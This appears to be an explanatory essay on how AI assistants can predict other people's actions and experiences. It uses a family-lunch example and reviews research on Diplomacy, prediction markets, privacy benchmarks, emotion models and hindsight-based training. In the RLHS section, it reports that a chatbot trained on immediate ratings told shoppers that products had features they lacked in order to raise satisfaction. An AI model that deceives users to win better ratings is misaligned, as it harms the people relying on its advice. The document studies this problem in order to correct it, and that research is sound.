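Ni and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 examples from each setting, and gave OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol only instructions. Each model made predictions under two conditions. In one, it received everyone's actions, including what the others did during the period it had to predict. In the other, it received only the agent's own action, as it would in practice. The table shows how often each model predicted the whole board exactly in Diplomacy, and how often it correctly predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same on Polymarket.

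| Model | Diplomacy, everyone's orders | Diplomacy, own orders only | Polymarket, everyone's orders | Polymarket, own orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% | 43.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.7% | 20.1% | 66.1% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.1% | 20.8% | 65.5% | 60.2% |

Exact matching is a harsh measure because it counts the whole board as wrong if one army is misplaced. When Ni and colleagues scored each unit separately, Qwen3-8B fell only from 97.7 to 84.3 out of 100. But 84.3 is a weak forecast, since copying the old board scores 81.5.

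The other players matter most in the phases when armies move and fight. In those phases, Qwen3-8B predicted 30.8% of boards correctly when given everyone's orders, and 1.8% when given only its own player's orders. A simple rule that carries out that player's orders and leaves everyone else in place got 1.9%.

The combinatorial problem also appears in these games. DipNet, a program that learned from many more human games, predicted 45.9% of the other players' individual orders correctly. But even with the rules program working out the results, it predicted the right board in only 0.1% of movement phases. If six orders each had a 45.9% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all six would be right less than 1% of the time, and a Diplomacy board can have more than 30 units.

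The effect was smaller in Polymarket, partly because the agent's own orders were often large enough to move the price. Knowing the other traders' orders raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by about one percentage point in those cases, compared with about 22 points when the agent did nothing. An assistant should likewise be more confident about the result of an action that depends mainly on the assistant, such as changing a train ticket, than about the success of a lunch that depends on six other people.

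### More data, more history and larger models

More training data helped Qwen3-1.7B learn the rules of Diplomacy, but it hardly helped the model anticipate the players.

| Training examples | Everyone's orders | Own orders only | Own orders only, movement phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 48.9% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
| 20,000 | 59.7% | 20.1% | 1.6% |
| 80,000 | 74.7% | 23.0% | 1.9% |
| 320,000 | 88.4% | 25.4% | 1.9% |

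Qwen3-8B, trained on the largest set, reached 93.8% when given every player's orders and 24.4% when given only its own player's. With 20,000 examples and only one player's orders, a 0.6-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter one (20.5% and 20.8%).

Longer histories also made little difference. Adding the previous phase raised the score of a version of Qwen3-1.7B from 19.9% to 22.2%, but with ten phases it scored 20.8%. GPT-6-Sol rose from 7.5% to 11.9% with one earlier phase, then fell to 9.8% with ten. In movement phases, both stayed below 2% however much history they received. When Ni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write down the other players' orders before predicting the board, its score rose only from 20.8% to 22.9%.

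Ni and colleagues found that showing the models the players' messages did little to improve their predictions. They tested this on a separate set of games that allowed negotiation, giving the model every message the agent had sent or received in that phase. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on these games scored 18.3% without the messages and 18.2% with them. GPT-6-Sol improved from 8.9% to 11.1%, but it also reached 10.2% when the text of the messages was blank. In 44% of the test cases, the agent had no messages in that phase. Diplomacy players also often have reason to mislead one another, so messages from Ana's relatives are probably a better guide to what the relatives will do.

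### Longer forecasts and plans

Errors also build up faster over several steps when other people's actions are hidden. In one test, Qwen3-8B predicted five phases in a row, starting each prediction from its previous one. Its score for individual units after the five phases was 94.1 when it was given everyone's orders and 55.4 when it was given only its own player's. With only its own player's orders but the real board before each phase, it scored 86.5. Replanning after each observation, as WebDreamer does on web pages, therefore matters even more when other people are acting.

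Ni and colleagues also changed the agent's orders and compared the predicted effect with the real one. When the change made no difference to the next board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference 59.6% of the time. When it was given the other players' orders, this fell to 29.4%. The false differences may arise partly because the model predicts different moves by the other players for each version of the agent's orders, then counts the results as effects of the agent's choice.

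Ana's assistant could make the same mistake when it compares two restaurants. If it happens to simulate a rail strike only for the second restaurant, the first will look better for no good reason. It could reduce this problem by testing both restaurants against the same simulated strikes, illnesses and other events that don't depend on its choice.

The GPT-6 models had the opposite result. GPT-6-Sol predicted nonexistent differences in 83.3% of cases when it was given the other players' orders and in 40.4% when it wasn't. Part of this was random variation in its answers. When Ni and colleagues repeated the same prompts, GPT-6-Sol gave a consistent prediction in only 3 of 17 groups. An assistant built on such a model might need to average several predictions before relying on a small difference between two options.

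Plans made inside the models also did better there than in the real game. DipNet controlled the agent and its six opponents in 500 games. The agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres (the territories that players compete for) after ten phases as at the start. When Qwen3-8B simulated the game and had to predict the opponents' orders, the agent succeeded in 82.8% of games. When Ni and colleagues replayed the agent's orders in the real game, they succeeded in only 42.2% of games. An agent that played the real game from the start succeeded in 65.0%.

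Some of that loss came from following a fixed plan. The agent in the real game saw the board after every phase and could adjust, while the replayed orders stayed the same whatever the opponents did. Even when the model knew the opponents' orders during planning, success fell from 55.6% in the simulation to 50.6% in the replay. The drop was much larger when the model didn't know those orders, which suggests that the opponents it imagined were too easy to beat. Similarly, a lunch plan would look better than it is if the simulated relatives were more agreeable than the real ones.

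Knowing the opponents' orders also helped the agent choose between moves. Given those orders and ten options at each movement phase, a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on 320,000 examples chose almost as well as the rules program. Without the orders, the agent gained almost nothing from comparing more options, although the model predicted larger gains for the moves it picked as the number of options grew.

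An inaccurate world model can still generate useful training data. A game-playing model trained on 1,000 successful real games succeeded in 47.5% of 200 test games. Adding 1,000 games generated by a world model raised this to 53.5%, almost as much as adding 1,000 real games (54.0%). A second thousand generated games added less than real ones would have, so generated games could replace only some of the real ones.

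These results cover only two settings, and Ni and colleagues converted the raw logs into tidy descriptions before giving them to the models. The researchers could check alternative actions and plans only in Diplomacy. The prediction tests used records of real people, but the opponents in the planning tests were copies of a program that never learned. People who notice an agent's habits and adapt to them could be harder to plan against. On the other hand, Ana's relatives would usually tell her their plans if she asked, whereas Diplomacy players hide their orders from one another.

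### Asking people what the assistant doesn't know

When an assistant can't see what other people are doing, asking them can reveal most of the actions its forecast depends on. Before booking, it could ask the six relatives which Saturdays they have free. But it has to decide whom to ask, what to reveal in the question, and whether to write to one person or the whole group.

Suppose Ana's sister knows that their mother has trouble with stairs after an operation, and their mother doesn't want anyone else to know. The assistant should ask the sister privately whether a restaurant on the first floor would suit everyone. If it asks in the family chat, it may not get an honest answer. If it explains in the chat why it rejected the restaurant, it reveals the secret.

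*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can handle this kind of problem. Its benchmark, which Pham and colleagues also used to test DSWM, has 160 workplace scenarios, each with three to five simulated people who hold different information. They can write to the whole group or send private messages. Their instructions state which facts they may share publicly, which they may share only in private, and which they must keep secret.

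An LLM judge scores how well the agents share what they should, how well they ask for what they need, how quickly they get it, and how often they commit serious privacy violations. The overall score combines all four. The table shows scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5, each with ordinary instructions and with the benchmark method that gave it the highest overall score. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better except for privacy violations.

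| Measure | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, running record of others | GPT-5, ordinary | GPT-5, fresh notes on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 0.438 | 0.542 | 0.751 | 0.776 |
| Asking | 0.153 | 0.274 | 0.216 | 0.288 |
| Speed | 0.159 | 0.447 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Serious privacy violations | 0.092 | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| Overall | 0.153 | 0.402 | 0.526 | 0.621 |

With the "running record" method, the agent keeps notes on what each of the others knows, wants and thinks of it, and updates these notes after new messages. With "fresh notes", the language model analyses the whole conversation again in a separate call before each turn. Both methods raised the overall score for all six models in the study.

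Asking was the weakest skill for every model. In 79.8% of the cases where an agent failed to request something properly, it never asked. It asked the wrong person in 10.3% and used the wrong channel in 9.9%. Agents exchanged most of their useful information in the first four rounds, though conversations averaged about 18 rounds. They rarely went back to a question they had missed.

YS and colleagues also checked whether the running record helped only because it made the agent take notes. They gave GPT-4o a record of the same size that covered its own plans instead of the other agents. Its overall score was 0.329 with this record, compared with 0.402 with the record about others and 0.275 with step-by-step reasoning about privacy. But the record of its own plans scored higher on asking, at 0.332 compared with 0.274. An assistant should therefore probably track both what it still needs to find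 out and what everyone else knows.

With the fresh notes, GPT-4o shared information better and leaked less. Its sharing score rose from 0.438 to 0.523, and its violation score fell from 0.092 to 0.019. Across all the models, the percentage of scenarios with at least one violation fell from 30.9% to 12.8%.

The judge seems fairly reliable here, since two of the researchers checked its decisions on 30 conversations and agreed with 94.7% of them. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may ask better questions. The scenarios also make protecting privacy easier than it would be for Ana's assistant, because they label every secret. Her assistant would have to work out for itself that the operation is confidential.

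### What an open setting adds

Ana's family lunch lacks the limits of a game of Diplomacy, which has seven known players, a board everyone can see and rules that never change. Her sister may bring a new partner the assistant has never heard of. A rail strike or a burst pipe at the restaurant may disrupt the plan, and the relatives may discuss the plan in a chat that Ana and her assistant can't see.

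Private conversations can be especially misleading because one conversation may explain several replies. If three relatives decline a restaurant invitation within an hour, they may have agreed among themselves to hold a surprise party for Ana's mother that day. The assistant would be wrong to count their replies as three independent pieces of evidence that they dislike the restaurant.

An assistant can't list every possible surprise, but it can leave room for them. Suppose it predicts a successful lunch with 90% probability if nothing unexpected happens, and there is a 10% chance of a surprise whose effect it can't predict. The probability of success without a surprise is

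$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81.$$

The surprise adds between 0 and 10 percentage points, depending on whether it always ruins the lunch or never does, so the overall probability is between 81% and 91%. The assistant still has to estimate the 10%, perhaps from how often past family plans have changed for reasons it didn't foresee. DSWM's "anything else" entry similarly allows for unexpected replies, but not for an unexpected person who was never part of the conversation.

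Conventions can also change. The relatives may once have expected a phone call about an important lunch but now consider a group chat message polite. A model that learned the old convention will keep predicting that a message will offend them, and planning more carefully with the same model won't help. Chu and colleagues reserve their highest level of world modelling for systems that collect new evidence, revise the model itself when its predictions keep failing, and check the revision before using it. Because a family may hold only a few such lunches a year, the assistant could take years to learn a new convention from outcomes alone, and asking Ana would be quicker.

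### Predicting how news changes a group's beliefs

Outside events can also change what many people believe at once. In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the makers of GDP-Zero, try to predict these changes. They measure collective belief by prices on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. If the price of "yes" on an interest-rate rise goes from 0.69 to 0.84, they take this to mean that traders think the rise has become more likely.

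Their model gives each recent news story a probability of being the one that will move the price, and separately predicts how far each story would move it. The forecast for tomorrow's price is

$$\hat v_{t+1} = v_t + \sum_{i \ge 1} P(Z_t = i)\, \mu(s_t, e_i),$$

where $v_t$ is today's price, $P(Z_t = i)$ is the probability that story $i$ is the driver, and $\mu(s_t, e_i)$ is the change it would cause given the recent prices $s_t$. Any remaining probability goes to no news having an effect, which leaves the price where it is. In one example about a possible meeting between Trump and Putin, the model gave a story about a Russia-Ukraine peace deal a probability of 0.583 and a predicted effect of +0.12. That story therefore added about 0.07 to the forecast.

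The data had no labels showing which news story caused which price change, so during training a larger language model used the news and the price movement that followed to judge which story best explained the change. Yu and colleagues trained their own models to make this judgement without seeing the outcome. The data came from more than 3,000 real markets between December 2022 and January 2026, and the test period started in November 2025.

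The results were best for price changes that the larger model had linked to a news story. For those changes, Yu and colleagues' model correctly predicted the direction 84.5% of the time on Kalshi, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.5, and 68.5% of the time on Polymarket, compared with 53.4%. But a forecaster couldn't know in advance which changes these would be, because the larger model had used the outcome to select them. The selected changes made up only about 19% of the Kalshi cases and 10% of those on Polymarket.

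Across all the test cases, accuracy was 58.9% on Kalshi, slightly above GPT-5.5's 56.4%. On Polymarket it was 53.5%, below the 59.2% of a method that used only past prices. News may explain less on Polymarket, where about 42% of large price moves later reversed, compared with 17% on Kalshi. Yu and colleagues suspect that automated trading causes many of them.

They conclude that the main difficulty is picking the right story. Accuracy on the Kalshi cases linked to news rose to 89.4% when they replaced the forecast of which story would matter with the choice of the larger model, which had been given the outcome. However, this choice may also have revealed the direction of the price change, because a model shown a rise will tend to choose a story that explains a rise. The larger model also made clear mistakes, such as using the same article about the cryptocurrency Ethereum to explain changes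 in several different markets, whichever way their prices had moved.

Market prices average the beliefs of many traders, so individual quirks partly cancel out. Ana's family is too small for that, and no market price measures whether her mother feels welcome. It is still useful to separate finding the relevant event from predicting its effect. If the relatives become less keen on the lunch after a day of bad news, the assistant should first consider whether they are worried about the trains, the cost or something unrelated, because each worry calls for a different reply.

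### When people react to the forecast

Yu and colleagues warn that publishing such forecasts could distort the beliefs the forecasts are meant to measure, because traders may act on what is published. The same can happen with a forecast about Ana's sister. If Ana tells her "we assumed you wouldn't make it", the sister may feel that nobody expects her and stay home.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for cases in which a model's predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. A model trained on people's past behaviour may then be wrong about their future behaviour, because they have reacted to the model.

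Suppose the assistant tells the family that Ana's sister will come with probability $q$, and let $f(q)$ be the real probability after everyone has reacted. The forecast is accurate only if

$$f(q) = q.$$

If she is more eager to come when others expect her, a forecast of $q$ might make her real probability of coming $f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q$. A forecast of 80% then produces a real probability of 70%. Correcting the forecast to 70% lowers the real probability to 65%, and further corrections bring both closer to 60%, where they agree.

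Other reactions can make corrections fail. Imagine an uncle who dislikes crowded tables and becomes less likely to come when the assistant predicts a large turnout. Let $q$ now be the predicted share of relatives who will come, and suppose that he and relatives like him each come with probability $1.32 - 1.2q$ for middling values of $q$. A forecast of 50% leads to a turnout of 72%, and correcting the forecast to 72% leads to a turnout of about 46%. Each correction overshoots by more than the last, although a forecast of 60% would have been right. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining settles down if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to the model, given certain conditions on how the model's errors are measured.

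A forecast can stay accurate after the assistant acts on it and still be a bad one. If the assistant predicts that Ana's sister won't come and so doesn't invite her, she won't come, and the forecast will look correct even if she would gladly have accepted an invitation. The assistant should therefore estimate what would happen if it invited her, and should sometimes invite people it expects to decline.

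The assistant can use the expected-value rule to account for some of these reactions by comparing the outcomes of telling the sister about the forecast with those of keeping it private. But people also learn over time. If the assistant offers a better date whenever Ana's brother hesitates, he may start to hesitate on purpose, and his earlier replies will no longer be a good guide to what he wants.

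### When other people have assistants too

Ana's brother may have an assistant that forecasts what Ana's assistant will do. Suppose each assistant will order a cake if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to order one. From past lunches, both estimate that chance at 30%. They both order a cake, and both estimates turn out to be wrong because each assistant made the same calculation.

Predicting one step further doesn't solve the problem. If each assistant predicts that the other will order a cake, neither orders one. If each goes another step and predicts that the other won't order, they both order again. An assistant would need a reason to expect the other to stop at a particular step, and past lunches that people organised themselves may not provide one.

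The problem could be worse if both assistants use the same language model. In one version of Savcisens and colleagues' experiment, every agent had the same model, role and instructions, so they all started with the same belief. Ana's and her brother's assistants would know different things about their users but might still make similar mistakes at the same time. Ni and colleagues' planning tests don't show how well a world model would work here, because the opponents in those tests didn't use one to forecast the agent's moves.

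The assistants could avoid the second cake by sending a message. If Ana's assistant writes "we'll bring the cake" and the other one confirms, neither has to guess. But their users may have private reasons for their choices, so each assistant also has to decide how much it can tell the other.

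## Estimating what the interaction will be like for the users

Ana's mother is coming for the weekend of the family lunch, and on Thursday she asks whether she can stay until the following Wednesday. The calendar is free, so the assistant could accept at once, or suggest that Ana and Ben talk about it first. Ben will probably write "fine" in either case. A model that predicts only replies would therefore predict the same result for him from both actions, although they could lead to very different weeks.

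### Four things to predict

When the assistant predicts a social experience, it can predict at least four things. *Feeling at the time* is what someone feels during the interaction. *Satisfaction afterwards* is how they rate it soon after it ends. The *effect on a relationship* is a change between two people, such as a change in how much Ben trusts Ana to consult him. *Judgement once the consequences are known* is the rating someone gives after finding out what the action led to.

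Suppose Ben has to work from home early that week and hasn't told anyone. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome measure | Accept: Ana | Accept: Ben | Talk first: Ana | Talk first: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling at the time | 85 | 55 | 45 | 40 |
| Satisfaction that evening | 80 | 50 | 65 | 70 |
| Closeness to each other a month later (50 means no change) | 45 | 35 | 60 | 60 |
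| Judgement after the visit | 50 | 30 | 75 | 75 |

Accepting at once feels better for both of them, with an average of 70 compared with 42.5 for the awkward conversation. By the end of the visit, accepting averages 40 and the awkward conversation averages 75. An assistant would therefore choose differently depending on which row it tried to predict.

Ana is satisfied that evening but judges the decision differently after the visit, because by then she has learned that Ben was taking calls in the bedroom for three days. If nobody told her, she might stay satisfied with a decision that had gone badly for him.

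The later measures are also harder to learn from. The assistant can ask how a conversation went within minutes of its ending, but many things besides the visit affect how close Ana and Ben are a month later, and a quarrel about money could easily matter more than the visit.

### How well people predict their own experience

The assistant could ask Ana and Ben how they expect to feel. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who call such predictions *affective forecasts*, found that people tend to overestimate how strongly they will react to an event and how long the feeling will last. One reason is that people picture the event by itself and forget what else will be going on. Ben might dread the extra days because he imagines a guest outside his door, without thinking of the work, meals and television that would fill most of the time.

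People can also be wrong about whether an experience will be pleasant. In a study published in 2014, Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder asked commuters in Chicago to talk to a stranger, sit alone or do what they normally did. A separate group only predicted how each journey would feel, according to Scientific American. That group expected talking to be the least enjoyable, but the commuters who talked enjoyed their journeys most.

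Epley and Schroeder also asked commuters what share of their fellow passengers would be willing to talk. The average guess was about 40%, but everyone in the experiment who tried to start a conversation found a willing neighbour, according to the BBC's *The surprising benefits of talking to strangers*. The participants chose whom to approach and probably avoided people who looked busy, so the result doesn't show that every passenger was willing.

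*Hello, stranger?* (Schroeder, Lyons and Epley, 2022) repeated the experiment with train commuters around London. The researchers recruited 466 people at four stations and randomly assigned them to the same three conditions. Participants rated how happy, sad and pleasant they expected the journey to be compared with normal, and answered the same questions afterwards. The table shows the average ratings of the 383 who finished, on a scale from −3 to 3.

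| Instruction | Expected before the journey | Reported after the journey |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to a stranger | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sit alone | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Do what you normally do | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Psychologists often express such differences as *Cohen's d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Talking beat sitting alone by a *d* of 0.55 and a normal journey by 0.50. Both are medium-sized effects. The averages include everyone assigned to talk, even the 22% who didn't.

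Unlike the commuters in Chicago, the Londoners expected to enjoy talking more than the alternatives. They underestimated how much they would enjoy it only slightly (*d* = 0.17), and the evidence for that gap is weak (*p* = 0.047). Participants who had just written down a prediction may also have given similar answers afterwards to be consistent.

Schroeder and colleagues think the wording of the question explains the difference between the cities. By mistake, they had asked Londoners to imagine having the conversation, while the Chicago study had asked people to imagine *trying* to have one. They tested this on 148 other commuters, who only made predictions. Those who imagined succeeding expected a rating of 1.00, and those who imagined trying expected 0.48 (*d* = 0.43). The wording didn't affect predictions about sitting alone or travelling as usual. People seem to expect a pleasant conversation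 but worry about starting it.

Amit Kumar and Epley found a similar pattern with old friends. In their experiments, people felt more connected when they talked than when they typed, and no more awkward. UT Austin's *phone calls create stronger bonds than text based communications* reports that a phone call took about as long as reading and answering email. McCombs School of Business' *When We Fear an Awkward Phone Call, We Often Turn to Text* reports that fear of an awkward call influenced participants' choice between calling and typing more than the prospect of feeling connected did.

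### Learning from what users expect to enjoy

An assistant that treated users' stated expectations as accurate would learn the errors in them along with the users' real tastes. If Ben always says he would rather text Ana's mother than call her, this assistant will keep drafting texts. He will then make few calls, so neither he nor the assistant will find out whether he enjoys them.

Asking users to rate an event both before and after it would reveal some of these errors. Suppose Ben expects to rate three family evenings 3, 4 and 3 out of 7, and afterwards rates them 5, 4 and 5. He has underestimated them by 1.3 points on average, so if he expects to rate the next one 3, the assistant might predict 4.3. But three evenings are very little evidence, and Ben agreed to attend all of them. The ones he refused might have been worse.

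The same kind of selection affected the London experiment. About 11% of the people assigned to talk left after hearing their instructions, compared with about 1% of those assigned to sit alone. The commuters who stayed may have been more likely to enjoy a conversation.

Corrections based on other people are even less reliable for one person. The Londoners underestimated how much they would enjoy talking by 0.16 points on average, but their reported ratings had a standard deviation of 0.98. Adding 0.16 to Ben's forecast would hardly improve it, and other commuters' average enjoyment is no reason to ignore him when he says he wants a quiet evening.

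The assistant should also ask separately how a user feels about starting an interaction and about taking part in it. If Ben likes talking to Ana's mother but dreads calling her unannounced, the assistant could help by arranging a time for the call. If it learned only that he "dislikes phone calls", it would avoid arranging conversations he enjoys.

### Where the labels come from

Constantly asking users for ratings would tire them, so researchers also train models to estimate their experience. These models learn from *labels*, the answers that training treats as correct. A model trained to predict "emotion" or "satisfaction" can be no more informative than its labels, which often come from another model.

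Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Emotional World Model*, made emotion part of the predicted state. Their model, LEWM, divides each forecast into two steps:

$$p(S_{t+1}, E_{t+1} \mid S_t, E_t, H_t) = p(E_{t+1} \mid S_t, E_t, H_t)\; p(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, E_t, H_t, E_{t+1})$$

$S_t$ is what a camera and microphone record, $E_t$ is the person's emotion, and $H_t$ describes what the person does between the two moments. LEWM first predicts the next emotion and then uses it to predict the next images and sounds. In Ana's home, it might predict that Ben will become annoyed when he sees the calendar, and then predict his expression and tone of voice.

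The training data contain 10,850 changes of emotion from TikTok and Douyin videos and eight television series, including *Friends* and *The Office*. One model described what the main person in each clip did. GPT-5 then read the description and chose one of seven labels, such as anger or happiness. Song and colleagues kept a clip if at least three of five runs gave the same pair of emotions. Three people checked 10% of the clips and agreed fairly well on whether the emotions were plausible (a score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement).

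The people in the clips didn't report how they felt, and those in the television series were acting. Actors also make a character's feelings visible to an audience, while Ben hides his annoyance by saying "fine". The labels therefore describe what an observer would infer, and those inferences may be least accurate in the cases where the assistant most needs help.

Song and colleagues report an accuracy improvement of up to 45.72% over an older model, measured by how closely LEWM's predicted video resembles the real one. Much of that gain came from training on the new clips. The video similarity score was 0.22 for the older model, 0.56 after training without emotion, and 0.67 for the full system. Nearly 80% of the changes in the data end in a neutral emotion, so a model could match most of the labels by always predicting "neutral".

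LEWM also recognised emotions better than the older model, with its largest gain on MELD, a set of labelled dialogue from *Friends*. LEWM's training data includes *Friends*, so some of the improvement may come from having trained on the programme.

A language model can also estimate satisfaction from the text of a conversation. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-70B played a customer who consulted a shop's chatbot and then rated the service from 1 to 5. It was told to give the lowest rating for misleading or irrelevant answers and the highest for clear, accurate and helpful ones. But the customer couldn't see the product details, so a confident false answer could get the same rating as a true one.

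Other systems infer enjoyment from behaviour. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) gives the example of a streaming service that treats repeated pauses as a sign that a viewer isn't enjoying a film. A household assistant might notice that Ben leaves the room whenever the visit comes up, but he could be leaving to answer the phone.

Pham and colleagues trained their forecasting model, DSWM, on conversations that LLM judges scored for trust. Both participants were simulated, so the scores couldn't be compared with anyone's actual feelings. The table shows how much the labels behind similar-sounding measures can differ.

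| Measure | What the label records | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant journey, in the London experiment | The traveller's own rating | The traveller |
| Emotion in LEWM | How a person in a clip appears to feel | GPT-5, reading another model's description |
| Satisfaction in RLHS simulations | How good the advice seemed | Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customer |
| Trust in DSWM's training | How much trust a simulated conversation appears to contain | An LLM judge |
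| Enjoyment of a film | Whether someone kept watching | The viewer, without giving a rating |

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Even an honest rating from a real person can be misleading if it comes too early. Liang and colleagues studied this problem in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots in which evaluators compare answers and the chatbot becomes more likely to give the kind they prefer. If evaluators judge advice before knowing how it turned out, the chatbot can get better ratings by making people too optimistic.

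Suppose the assistant tells Ana that a visit until Wednesday suits everyone. The value she places on this advice immediately afterwards depends on what she now believes, while its value in hindsight depends on what happens:

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s p_W(s)\,U(s)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability that Ana gives to outcome $s$ after reading the message, and $p_W(s)$ is the probability from a world model that isn't given the message. Let the visit be worth 1 if Ben is happy with it and −1 if he isn't. If the message makes Ana 95% sure that he is happy, she values the advice at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the world model's probability that he is happy is 40%, the hindsight value is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. A more reassuring message would raise Ana's value but leave the hindsight value unchanged.

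Liang and colleagues' method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), uses the second kind of rating. After the conversation, the simulated customer decides what to buy, and a world model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the required resolution. The evaluator chooses which of two shops gave better service only after this simulation. For training, Llama-3.1-70B acted as customer, world model and evaluator, so none of these ratings came from people.

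The main task was shopping, with further tests on restaurants and online courses. The chatbot knew the details of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. The customer's *true utility* was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would get 0.77.

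In the simulations, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. In one example, none of the three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight correctly told the customer that none did.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online in the United States to test chatbots trained in the two ways. Each person received a shopping requirement, chose questions for one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

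| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, although one chatbot gave much worse advice. The gap in hindsight ratings corresponds to a *d* of about 0.8. People's immediate ratings were correlated with their true utility when they used the chatbot trained on hindsight, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. Ana's first reaction may therefore be a useful measure only while the assistant is honest with her.

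This is good evidence that people change their ratings when they learn a relevant fact, but it isn't a test of long-term satisfaction. The participants were playing a role, they didn't keep the products, and half of them finished the study in under five minutes. The success of a purchase also depended on a single fact, while a family visit has many consequences, and Ana and Ben may disagree about which ones matter.

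The length of the simulated future matters too. Liang and colleagues show that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the evaluator sees further ahead. If each day counts for 90% as much as the day before, the first seven days still leave out

$$0.9^7 \approx 48\%$$

of the total weight, while the first 30 days leave out only about 4%. That calculation assumes an accurate simulation. The longer rollout would be less reliable for a family, because errors in predicting people build up.

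Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model gives the chatbot no reason to mislead anyone, provided the model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot writes. The errors can still produce bad advice. For example, if neither the assistant nor its world model has the information that Ben will be working from home, the simulated visit will go well and Ana will approve of accepting it.

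### Comparing a model's ratings with people's

Llama-3.1-70B supplied the training labels, so Liang and colleagues checked whether people would have given the same ones. They had 30 participants evaluate each of ten training scenarios. The participants consulted chatbots from two shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop they preferred. Llama's preference matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched the participants' 95% of the time.

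Ten scenarios are too few to show that the agreement is nearly perfect. A model that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. The majority vote also hides disagreement. If 18 people prefer one shop and 12 prefer the other, a model that picks the first counts as correct, although it is wrong about 40% of the people. The assistant needs to predict Ana and Ben separately, and a household of two may have no majority.

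These participants at least judged conversations they had taken part in, whereas the researcher who checked Pham and colleagues' LLM judge only read the conversations. Two observers could agree that Ben was content and both be wrong.

It would be more useful to compare a model's estimate with what Ben privately reports during a conversation, that evening, and after the visit. The assistant could then learn, for example, that the model predicts his immediate mood well but not how he will feel about the visit later. Whether simulated people respond like real ones is a separate question.

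### Experiences that change the person judging them

Hindsight ratings are easiest to interpret if people's standards stay the same. Liang and colleagues' equations keep the user's preferences fixed, which is reasonable for someone buying a television. But if the visit goes well and Ana suggests that her mother move in permanently, a year of living together might change what Ana and Ben want from family life.

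The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't apply the usual rule for comparing actions to some experiences. Villiger explains Paul's argument using the decision to become a parent. People can learn what being a parent is like only by becoming one, so they can't know its value to them beforehand. They therefore can't calculate the expected value of having a child or compare it with the value of remaining childless. Paul calls such an experience an *epistemic transformation* because it gives people knowledge they couldn't otherwise have.

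Parenthood may also be a *personal transformation*, meaning that it changes what someone values. A person who loves parties may come to prefer evenings at home. Even a perfect description of those evenings wouldn't settle whether to judge them by the person's present tastes or their later ones.

One reply is that people can rely on testimony. Ana could ask families who live with a grandparent, or the assistant could collect many such accounts to predict how a similar household would feel. Villiger objects that other people's values are hard to convert into Ana's. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit requires two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and people don't seem to share such fixed points for value. Ratings such as "liked" and "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently.

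These problems also affect ratings of films and train journeys, but people still find those ratings useful. The problems make testimony imprecise, but they don't show that it is uninformative. Paul also objects that such a prediction gives the value for an average member of a group, so a person who relies on it is no longer guided by their own values.

A more personal model may not solve this problem. Researchers in medical ethics have proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", which would use a patient's emails and posts to predict what treatment the patient would want. Villiger argues that the personal data mostly help to place someone in a narrower group. Ana's messages about her mother, for example, predict how much Ana would like living with her only if the model has learned how similar messages relate to other people's experiences. The model could instead use patterns from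 Ana's own past, but she hasn't lived with her mother as an adult.

This objection seems too strong if it means the forecast is useless. Few experiences are new in every way. Ana grew up with her mother, and Ben has just spent several days with her in the house. An assistant could reasonably use both facts, along with other families' accounts, to give a wide range of possible outcomes. People may also value finding out what a new life is like, and they can judge how much that matters to them before they know whether they will enjoy it.

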